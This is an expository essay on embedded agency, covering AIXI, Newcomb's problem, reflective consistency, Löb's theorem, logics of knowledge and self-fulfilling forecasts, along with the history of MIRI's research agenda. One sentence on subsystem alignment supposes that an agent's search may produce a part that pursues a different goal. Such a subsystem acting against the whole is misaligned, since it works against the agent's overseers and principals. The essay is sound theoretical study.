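# Embedded Agency and Earlier Work on Self-Referential Belief and Decision

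## What an embedded agent is and why it must reason about itself

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, or an idealized program in a proof. Standard theories of rational belief and choice treat the agent as separate from its world. An embedded agent's own beliefs and choices are among the facts it has to predict, and several otherwise sound methods of reasoning fail on such facts. The name is recent and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, but logicians, economists, game theorists and philosophers had already worked on parts of the problem for decades.

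### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the subject with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he can be unsure only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can damage, improve or copy it.

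Emmy is an embedded agent, so she is part of the world she acts on. Her next action is a fact about that world, not an input she feeds into a function from outside. Since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the ones she never takes. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can also change her own thinking, for better or worse, because it runs on the same kind of parts as everything around her.

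A reader of the online sequence that the paper grew out of, also titled *Embedded Agency* (2018), objected to the point about size, asking why a part of the world can't hold a perfect picture of the whole when a fractal contains exact miniatures of itself. Another reader answered that this requires infinite sets, where a part can have as many points as the whole, and that real computers have finite memory. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a case that Demski and Garrabrant point out. The true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions could be short to write down, so a small agent might know them and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

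### AIXI, the model outsider

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, until a final step $m$. AIXI chooses its action at step $k$ like this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

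The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$ and represents one way the world might be. The last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, reproduce everything observed so far plus one imagined continuation. Each of these programs gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple worlds start with far more weight than complicated ones. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima work out a plan backwards from the end, repeatedly averaging over what the environment might return and taking the best of the agent's later actions, until only the present action is left to choose.

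Every hypothesis on AIXI's list is a program, but no program can compute AIXI. The last sum depends on what every possible program eventually outputs, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine even whether an arbitrary program halts. A world with a working AIXI inside it is therefore missing from AIXI's list of possible worlds. Limiting the agent's computation does not obviously help. An agent that runs every program up to some time limit will itself take longer than that limit, so it will also be missing from its own list. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. These agents are outside their environment, interact with it through fixed channels, and have to be bigger than anything they think about.

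### Four properties and four subproblems

Emmy differs from AIXI in four ways. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts resemble the parts of her environment. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as separate. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where its outputs are. They use the four properties to divide the subject into four subproblems.

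"Embedded Agency" uses "decision theory" to mean the problem of how to choose when no function from actions to outcomes is available. Self-reference enters because the agent may be able to predict its own choice. Suppose it rates each action $A$ by the probability of a good result $B$ given $A$, which is $P(A \,\&\, B)/P(A)$. If it is certain that it will not take $A$, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the fraction is undefined. An agent that is certain of its choice therefore cannot rate its alternatives this way.

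The subproblem of embedded world-models concerns descriptions of the world that fit inside the agent. The world to be described includes both the agent and the description itself. Making the description can change the world, so there may be no fact for the description to match until it has been made.

An agent that builds a smarter successor, or expects to learn, faces the problem of robust delegation. It has to judge reasoning that is like its own or better. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, is an obstacle to the most natural kind of self-trust. Justified trust in a more capable successor whose actions the agent cannot predict in detail is called Vingean reflection.

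The remaining problem is subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that searches a rich enough space of solutions may find one that itself pursues a different goal. This problem involves conflict more than self-reference, and the earlier work on self-referential belief and choice is least relevant to it.

### What goes wrong with ordinary belief

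The standard account of rational belief is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in, and on seeing evidence $e$ it updates each hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\, P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. Seeing one head raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.6. If that hypothesis is true, the agent will eventually become nearly certain of it.

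Now suppose the coin is fair, so both of the agent's hypotheses are false. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander at random. The agent forever swings between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. Its prior violates realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the true world positive probability.

Some of the Bayesian guarantee survives without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that one can treat hypotheses as experts and probabilities as trust. An agent that gives an expert a prior weight of one half will do worse than that expert by at most one bit in total, measured by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, however long the sequence runs. Its predictions therefore stay reasonably good, but its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may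 all be bad, and the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume realizability. That assumption fails for an embedded agent because the world is too big to be on its list of hypotheses. When the world also contains other agents who are modelling this one, it can be hard to write down any list that includes the truth, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem.

A second assumption, logical omniscience, is built into probability theory. A coherent set of probabilities gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Nobody can do this, so real reasoners face logical uncertainty. For example, someone who has never computed the trillionth digit of π would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about a tenth, although the definition of π already fixes the answer. In Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open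 Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains why logical uncertainty needs its own theory. Probabilities that ignore the logical relations between sentences are useless for reasoning, but respecting all of those relations requires logical omniscience. A theory of logical uncertainty therefore has to relax the coherence requirement, and the hard part is deciding where.

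Omniscience is a harmless idealization for Alexei, but it causes a problem for Emmy, because if she knows her own source code and all its consequences, she knows what she will do before she has decided. Dropping the assumption of omniscience reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a limited reasoner may still happen to work out its own next move.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

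The philosophical version of the problem with choice dates to 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already studied the player. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

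Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The player's choice cannot change what is already in the box. Let $q$ be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is.

Evidential decision theory rates an act by the payoff one should expect on learning that one has done it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who learns that she took one box should expect \$990,000. Someone who learns that she took both should expect 0.99 × \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,001,000, or \$11,000. Taking one box therefore rates higher, as it does with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

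One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor is rewarding a kind of irrationality, and that a one-boxer whose box is full still gives up an extra \$1,000. The evidential theory also gives bad advice in some cases. If a gene causes both a disease and a liking for some harmless food, a person who learns that she has eaten the food should think the disease more likely. A simple evidential reasoner therefore avoids the food, even though avoiding it does nothing to prevent the disease.

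An exact copy of an agent raises the same problem as such a predictor, and is more realistic because software is routinely copied. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact duplicate of itself. Suppose each gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting causes a better result for the agent whatever the twin does, so the causal theorist defects. The twin does too, and each gets \$1. The evidential theorist reasons that the twin will do whatever she does, so she cooperates and gets \$3.

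Emmy's situation adds a logical problem to the old philosophical dispute. If the two players are deterministic programs, then "this program cooperates" is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Soares observes that reasoning "if I cooperate, so does my copy, and if I defect, it defects" requires assigning probabilities to two statements, at least one of which is impossible. A theory of choice for such an agent therefore seems to need a theory of logical uncertainty first.

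### Reflective consistency and recursive hypotheses

Two ideas recur in the earlier work. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it endorses the way it reasons or decides even when free to change it. This means that the agent finds no reason to revise a belief after taking into account that it holds that belief, and would not replace its decision rule when judging by that rule. A *recursive hypothesis* is a hypothesis about a world that contains the person or program holding it, so its content depends on the holder's own beliefs or choices. The term is not standard, and most authors write "reflective" or "self-referential" instead.

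Suppose Ana has a report due on Friday. She works longer when she is more confident, so her true chance of finishing is $0.2 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the probability she herself gives to finishing. This is a recursive hypothesis because the chance it gives depends on what Ana believes. If she starts at 0.8, her true chance is 0.6. If she notices this and moves to 0.6, her chance drops to 0.5. Her belief matches the chance it produces only at 0.4, which is called a fixed point because the function maps it to itself. It is the only belief she can examine without having to revise it.

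Ana's editor knows her habits. On Monday he will pay her \$500 in advance if he expects her to spend Thursday evening on the report, an evening she values at \$50. Ana follows causal decision theory. By Thursday her choice can't affect whether she was paid, and staying in would only lose her the evening, so she would go out. The editor expects this and does not pay. But suppose that on Sunday Ana could bind herself to another rule, "stay in on Thursday if paid". By her own causal reasoning she should, because the editor would then pay her and she would be \$450 better off. Ana's present rule is not reflectively consistent, because she would replace it if she followed it on Sunday.

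A belief or a rule can pass the test without being correct. If Ana's chance of finishing had been $p$, every belief from 0 to 1 would have passed, including the pessimistic ones.

### Where the programme came from

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012) was an early attempt to treat the agent as part of its environment. It defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. Hibbard took up their framework in a chapter on embedded systems in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), along with two questions that no dualistic agent faces: how a system should value an increase in its own computing resources, and how it can avoid being predictable to others. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's definition still involves a sort of super-intelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent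 to place in it, whereas Emmy has to reason from within it.

At MIRI, the subject developed as part of a plan for AI safety. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed work on realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The work on world-models included the problem of naturalized induction. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, on which AIXI builds, can treat any program as a possible environment. An embedded agent must consider only environments that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein asked which environments those are, what it means for one of them to be simple, and how to score the agent's performance.

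Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as largely a rearrangement of that agenda. They published it as an online sequence in 2018, later added the section on self-reference, turned the sequence into a paper in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The biggest change from the agenda was the motive they gave. The 2014 agenda listed things worth understanding in order to build safe AI, while *Embedded Agency* presents a puzzle about how agents can exist in the world at all and mostly leaves aside the argument about usefulness.

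### The 2016 assessment

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed MIRI's agenda before deciding how much to give it. Eight outside academics assessed the progress made in individual papers. Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) considered the agenda's relevance, as did a program officer, Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours on it. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and noted that Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.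 It gave MIRI \$500,000 after considering \$1.5 million a year for two years.

Some of the reasons appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One adviser doubts that the logical obstacles to self-trust would be a problem for a probabilistic reasoner that judges its reliability from its track record, as people do. Another expects real systems to reason heuristically and use logic when it is useful, rather than run on proofs.

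MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and pointed to a stronger result, then unpublished, that had grown out of two of the criticized papers. Soares replied to the reviewers point by point. He answered a complaint about running time by saying that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms" and that, because the existing ideals of induction are uncomputable, even a hopelessly slow method counts as progress. He answered the point about heuristics by arguing that a heuristic approximates something, and if that thing would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar defence with a story in which a programmer complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model, and the theorist replies that running it was never the point. Soares and Fallenstein had offered a precedent from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe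 argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves far too large for any computer to complete, which made clear what a practical chess program was approximating.

The chess story is a better reply to the complaint about running time than to the complaint about relevance. It cannot show whether the logical form of Emmy's puzzles resembles anything in a trained, heuristic system, because everyone already agreed on what chess was. Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this when they say that whatever makes a model intractable can sometimes also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. Soares agreed with much of what the sceptical advisers wrote. He said the main disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic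 research can change which kind of AI arrives first.

A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to \$3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had very positively reviewed logical induction, MIRI's new theory of logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research's value, on balance, after hearing its advisers' arguments, but it now thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of great value was much more robust.

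### Who works on it now

The work has since spread beyond MIRI, and Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving the institute. Much of this research appears on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* index page lists his comparison of Löb's theorem with a newer related result (November 2025). It also lists several posts by Cole Wyeth, including one on embedded agents with unbounded computing power (July 2025) and one on what AIXI can teach about AI safety (March 2026). Vanessa Kosoy has continued her own mathematical programme with three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026. Alex Altair runs a fellowship called Dovetail for newcomers to the field. Agent foundations conferences took place at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, and an organization called AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026.

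## How a formal system can talk about itself

Ana's belief about her report depended on itself through her working hours, but a sentence can depend on itself directly. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ is not true". If $L$ is true, then what it states is correct, so it is not true. If $L$ is not true, then what it states is again correct, so it is true. This is the liar paradox, which historians often credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. Ana could settle on a belief of 0.4, but the liar sentence has no fixed point, because each truth value implies the other.

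Self-reference alone does not cause a contradiction. "This sentence contains four words" is false, and "This sentence is true" can be called either true or false without contradiction. Banning phrases like "this sentence" does not help, because logicians found in the 1930s that formal systems with no such phrase still contain sentences that behave like $L$. A formal system is a precise language together with axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms concern only the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

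### A description that includes itself

A complete self-description looks impossible at first. A text that quotes itself would have to quote the quotation, and so on forever. The way round this is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as a quotation:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this line writes out the same line. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in Python:

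```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

A program can contain a quoted description of the rest of its code. The rest rebuilds the quoted part by putting quotation marks around it, so the program can reproduce all of its code without an infinite regress. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code this way and use it in any further computation.

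An embedded agent, however small, can know its own code exactly, but it can't always work out what that code will do. Suppose a program $H$ could tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Someone could then write a program that reconstructs its own code, runs $H$ on it and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. $H$ would be wrong about that program, so no such $H$ exists. This is Turing's theorem, and it is why the possible worlds AIXI considers don't include any that contain AIXI itself.

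Kurt Gödel used the same trick in arithmetic. He gave every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas became statements about numbers. Write $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ for the code of $G$. The diagonal lemma states that for any property $F$ expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence $G$ for which the system proves

$$G \leftrightarrow F(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

To construct $G$, we take the formula with code $n$, replace its variable $x$ with the number $n$, and call the code of the result $d(n)$. Calculating $d(n)$ is mechanical, so arithmetic can define $d$ and prove its values. Let $B(x)$ be the formula "$d(x)$ has property $F$", let $k$ be the code of $B(x)$, and let $G$ be the sentence $B(k)$, which means "$d(k)$ has property $F$".

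The formula with code $k$ is $B(x)$. Replacing $x$ with $k$ gives $B(k)$, which is $G$, so $d(k)$ is the code of $G$. The system can prove this, and therefore proves that $G$ is equivalent to "$G$ has property $F$". The formal proof in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen, 2015) is more complicated because arithmetic has no symbol for $d$. There, $B(x)$ has to be "some number $y$ equals $d(x)$, and $y$ has property $F$".

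$B$ corresponds to the instruction in the quine, and $k$ to its quotation. Strictly speaking, $G$ is a statement about a number and doesn't refer to itself, but proofs need only the equivalence.

### Truth and provability

Alfred Tarski's theorem says that no consistent system that includes arithmetic can define truth for its own language. It follows almost at once from the diagonal lemma. Suppose such a system had a truth predicate, meaning a formula $T$ for which it proves $T(\ulcorner P \urcorner) \leftrightarrow P$ for every sentence $P$. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not $T$" gives a sentence $\lambda$ for which the system proves $\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg T(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$. Because $T$ is a truth predicate, the system also proves $\lambda \leftrightarrow T(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$. Together these make $T(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$ equivalent to its own negation,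 which contradicts the assumption that the system is consistent.

Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate that applies only to the languages below it. This rules out the liar sentence, but it also rules out some harmless sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) includes an example that Saul Kripke gave in 1975. Nixon claims that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones claims that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Each claim is about the other, so each would have to be in a higher language than the other, which is impossible. But the pair is paradoxical only if everything else Jones says about Watergate is true and exactly half of Nixon's other claims about Watergate are false. Two agents who model each other are in the same position, so a hierarchy doesn't suit them.

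Provability is easier to define than truth. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express "some number codes a proof of $P$". Write $\Box P$ for this. In 1955 Martin Löb picked out three facts about $\Box$, now called the derivability conditions, which hold for Peano Arithmetic and similar systems:

- *Necessitation*: if the system proves $P$, it also proves $\Box P$, because it can check the proof.
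- *Distribution*: the system proves $\Box(P \to Q) \to (\Box P \to \Box Q)$, because a proof of $P \to Q$ and a proof of $P$ combine into a proof of $Q$.
- *Introspection*: the system proves $\Box P \to \Box\Box P$, because it can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation itself.

Applying the diagonal lemma to "not provable" gives a sentence $G$ with $G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G$. If the system proved $G$, it would prove $\Box G$ by necessitation and $\neg\Box G$ from the equivalence. A consistent system therefore does not prove $G$, and so $G$ is true.

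Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside the system. Let $\bot$ be a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, so that $\neg\Box\bot$ expresses the system's consistency. Introspection gives $\Box G \to \Box\Box G$. Since the system proves $G \to \neg\Box G$, necessitation and distribution give $\Box G \to \Box\neg\Box G$. So if $G$ is provable, both $\Box G$ and its negation are provable, which gives $\Box G \to \Box\bot$. The contrapositive is $\neg\Box\bot \to \neg\Box G$, and $\neg\Box G$ is equivalent to $G$. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore prove $G$, which no consistent system does.

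The missing proof would not have been worth much as evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. It resembles "This sentence is true", which could apparently be either true or false. Löb showed that if a system proves $\Box P \to P$, then it proves $P$, so Henkin's sentence is always provable.

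The proof resembles Curry's paradox, a bad argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let $C$ be the sentence "If $C$ is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose $C$ is true. Then, by what $C$ means, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if $C$ is true, Santa Claus exists, which is $C$ itself. So $C$ is true, and Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic means "true".

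Löb replaced "true" with "provable". The argument then lacks a step from "$P$ is provable" to $P$, and the theorem's assumption supplies it. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* starts from a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$", which the diagonal lemma supplies. Written out, it takes ten lines, each of which the system proves:

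| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to P)$ | choice of $\psi$ |
| 2 | $\Box(\psi \to (\Box\psi \to P))$ | necessitation, line 1 |
| 3 | $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to P)$ | distribution, line 2 |
| 4 | $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box P)$ | distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$ | introspection |
| 6 | $\Box\psi \to \Box P$ | lines 4 and 5 |
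| 7 | $\Box\psi \to P$ | line 6 and the assumption $\Box P \to P$ |
| 8 | $\psi$ | line 7 and the choice of $\psi$ |
| 9 | $\Box\psi$ | necessitation, line 8 |
| 10 | $P$ | lines 7 and 9 |

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where $P$ is $\bot$. The formula $\Box\bot \to \bot$ is equivalent to $\neg\Box\bot$, which expresses the system's consistency, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves $\bot$.

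The theorem is more surprising when applied to ordinary sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who trusts Peano Arithmetic will accept that if Peano Arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But by the theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove that conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself, in which case the conditional adds nothing.

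Suppose a system that meets the derivability conditions proves "if this system proves $P$, then $P$" for every sentence $P$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves every $P$, including $0 = 1$. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove the statement for every $P$, even if all its proofs are sound. A stronger system can prove it about a weaker one. For example, one can add to Peano Arithmetic the axiom "if Peano Arithmetic proves $P$, then $P$" for every $P$, but the same limit applies to the enlarged system's own proofs.

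Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner that relies only on proof from endorsing its own method in general, which matters for reflective consistency. When such an agent considers building a successor with the same proof system, this difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem can also lead an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions to find a spurious proof that an action has bad results. The proof is valid only because the agent doesn't take that action.

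### Knowledge and belief

Löb's proof does not require $\Box$ to mean provability. In 1986 Raymond Smullyan described a complete parallel between systems that prove sentences and logicians who believe them. Löb's theorem also applies to anyone whose beliefs meet the derivability conditions and who can think about a sentence like $\psi$.

Knowledge leads to paradox even without introspection. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox of the knower, which Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes as a purified form of the surprise examination. (In that puzzle, a teacher announces an examination that the pupils will not foresee, and the pupils seem to prove that it cannot happen.) The knower paradox uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If it is false, somebody knows it, and since people can know only what is true, it must also be true. This contradiction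 proves that the sentence is true. But anyone who follows the proof then knows the sentence, which makes it false.

Montague turned this into a theorem in 1963. Write $KP$ for "$P$ is knowable". He assumed that whatever is knowable is true, that this principle is itself knowable, that the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, and that anything that follows from knowable things is knowable. Take a sentence $\lambda$ with $\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg K\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were knowable, it would be true, and therefore not knowable. So $\lambda$ is not knowable, which means that $\lambda$ is true. But every premise in this argument is knowable, so $\lambda$ is knowable too, which is a contradiction. A truth predicate would meet all four of Montague's assumptions, so his theorem implies Tarski's.

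Provability in Peano Arithmetic meets all of these assumptions except that the truth principle is knowable. Everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, but it can't prove this as a general principle. The sentence $\lambda$ is then Gödel's $G$, which is true and unproved, and the paradox disappears. A person could be in the same position if everything she knew were true but she did not know this as a general principle.

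Most formal work on knowledge avoids the paradox by instead using modal logics in which "knows" is an operator on sentences, like "not". These logics have no diagonal lemma, which makes them consistent but limits what they can express (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers them too limited to model human-like agents, because people can understand "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2" and a logic of human knowledge should be able to include it.

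Ahrenbach then adds self-referential sentences to the standard systems and finds that they all fail. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, has the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not. Together these imply introspection, so Löb's theorem applies. The theorem's premise, $KP \to P$, is already an axiom for every $P$, so the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Jaakko Hintikka rejected the second axiom but kept introspection, so his system, S4, fails too.

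The usual logic of belief, KD45, requires beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. Where Löb's theorem applies, even the consistency requirement leads to a contradiction. It is written $\neg B\bot$, which is equivalent to $B\bot \to \bot$, and $\bot$ then follows by the theorem. Kraus and Lehmann's combined system requires both that knowledge be true and that beliefs be consistent, and each requirement leads to a contradiction in this way.

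Ahrenbach solves this by dropping introspection. In his two replacement logics, an agent's beliefs are still consistent, what she knows is still true, and she still believes whatever she knows. In the first logic, she believes something only if her knowing it is compatible with her beliefs. In the second, she believes something only if her knowing it is compatible with what she knows, which is a weaker requirement. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger rule, under which she would believe that all her beliefs are knowledge, because it would bring introspection back.

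This prevents the derivation of Löb's theorem, but not Montague's. Both logics still contain the axiom $KP \to P$ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. If the language contains a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to $\neg K\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is a theorem by the argument above, the agent knows it, and the contradiction returns. This argument doesn't use introspection. It doesn't apply to the axioms for belief alone, since they don't require beliefs to be true, but the axioms for knowledge need a further restriction. One option, illustrated by Peano Arithmetic, is to keep the truth axiom as a fact about the agent but drop the assumption that she knows it.

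### Beliefs about another person's beliefs

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that two people's beliefs about each other can produce a similar paradox. Their example is "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Ann *believes* a claim about Bob if it is true in every state of mind she thinks he might be in. She *assumes* the claim, in their technical sense, if it is also true in no other state, which makes it the strongest claim she believes about him.

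Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, give a short proof. Let $D$ be the set of Ann's states in which she is sure that Bob has ruled out the state she is in. Suppose that in some state $x$, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes she is in $D$.

If $x$ is in $D$, then Ann pictures Bob as considering every state in $D$ possible, including $x$. So she is not sure that he has ruled out $x$, which means $x$ is not in $D$. If $x$ is not in $D$, then Ann pictures Bob as considering only states in $D$ possible, so she is sure that he has ruled out $x$, which means $x$ is in $D$. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such state exists.

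Ann's impossible belief is easy to define using only the two players' states, what each considers possible, and elementary logic. Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that no model of two players can have a state for every assumption definable this way. Some game theorists had relied on related completeness conditions to argue for particular solutions to games. The result resembles the grain of truth problem because any list of the states the players might be in leaves out some that they could describe, though here the beliefs are about possibility rather than probability.

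Abramsky and Zvesper trace the paradox to negation. They show that if Ann and Bob could hold all the definable beliefs, every definable operation on truth values would have a fixed point, but negation has none because it swaps true and false. Their argument is a two-person version of F. William Lawvere's 1969 lemma, which also covers the liar paradox, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. In a language without negation, every definable operation has a fixed point, and Brandenburger and Keisler built a complete model for such a language. One can also keep negation and allow values between true and false. If negation turns a value $p$ into $1 - p$, then one half is a fixed point, and a probabilistic truth predicate uses the values between 0 and 1.

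## Beliefs that affect their own truth

A forecast can change the event it is about, because people who hear it may act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting with an example from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel on to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out too. Each man's prediction changes what the other will do, and Morgenstern concluded that perfect foresight is impossible in such a case. He had similar doubts about forecasting an economy whose members read the forecasts.

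In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann solved the chase as a game. They assumed that catching Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty, that letting him escape abroad from Dover is worth −50, and that going on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury is worth 0. Moriarty should then go to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, and Moriarty catches him 48% of the time. Each man can know the other's probabilities without gaining any reason to change his own, so a forecast of Holmes's probabilities would not defeat itself the way a forecast of his destination would.

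### When a public forecast can be correct

Two papers from 1954 showed that many public forecasts can be correct even when people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, where producers who read a price forecast change how much they supply, which changes the price. Herbert Simon considered elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog. In both cases, a reaction function $f$ gives the result $f(p)$ that follows when the forecast is $p$. A forecast is correct if $f(p) = p$, so the correct forecasts are the fixed points of $f$.

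Suppose announcing a forecast $p$ makes an event's probability $0.8 - 0.5p$. Without a forecast, the probability would be 0.8, but announcing 0.8 lowers it to 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would make it 0.6, and announcing 0.6 would make it 0.5. The only correct forecast solves $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 0.53. In this example, a forecaster who kept replacing each forecast with the probability it produced would converge on this value, because each correction halves the remaining error.

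A correct forecast exists whenever $f$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $f(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$. It also changes continuously, so it must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of any finite number of quantities. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Grunberg and Modigliani used this theorem, and so did Simon.

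There may be no correct forecast if an event's probability depends discontinuously on the forecast. Suppose an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Any forecast below one half makes the event certain, and any other forecast makes it impossible, so no forecast is correct. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes a similar case, in which someone has to map a road while the builders, who can see the map, build the road so as to disprove it. A discontinuity can also arise when nobody is trying to disprove the forecast, for example if an authority evacuates a town only if the forecast risk reaches 50%.

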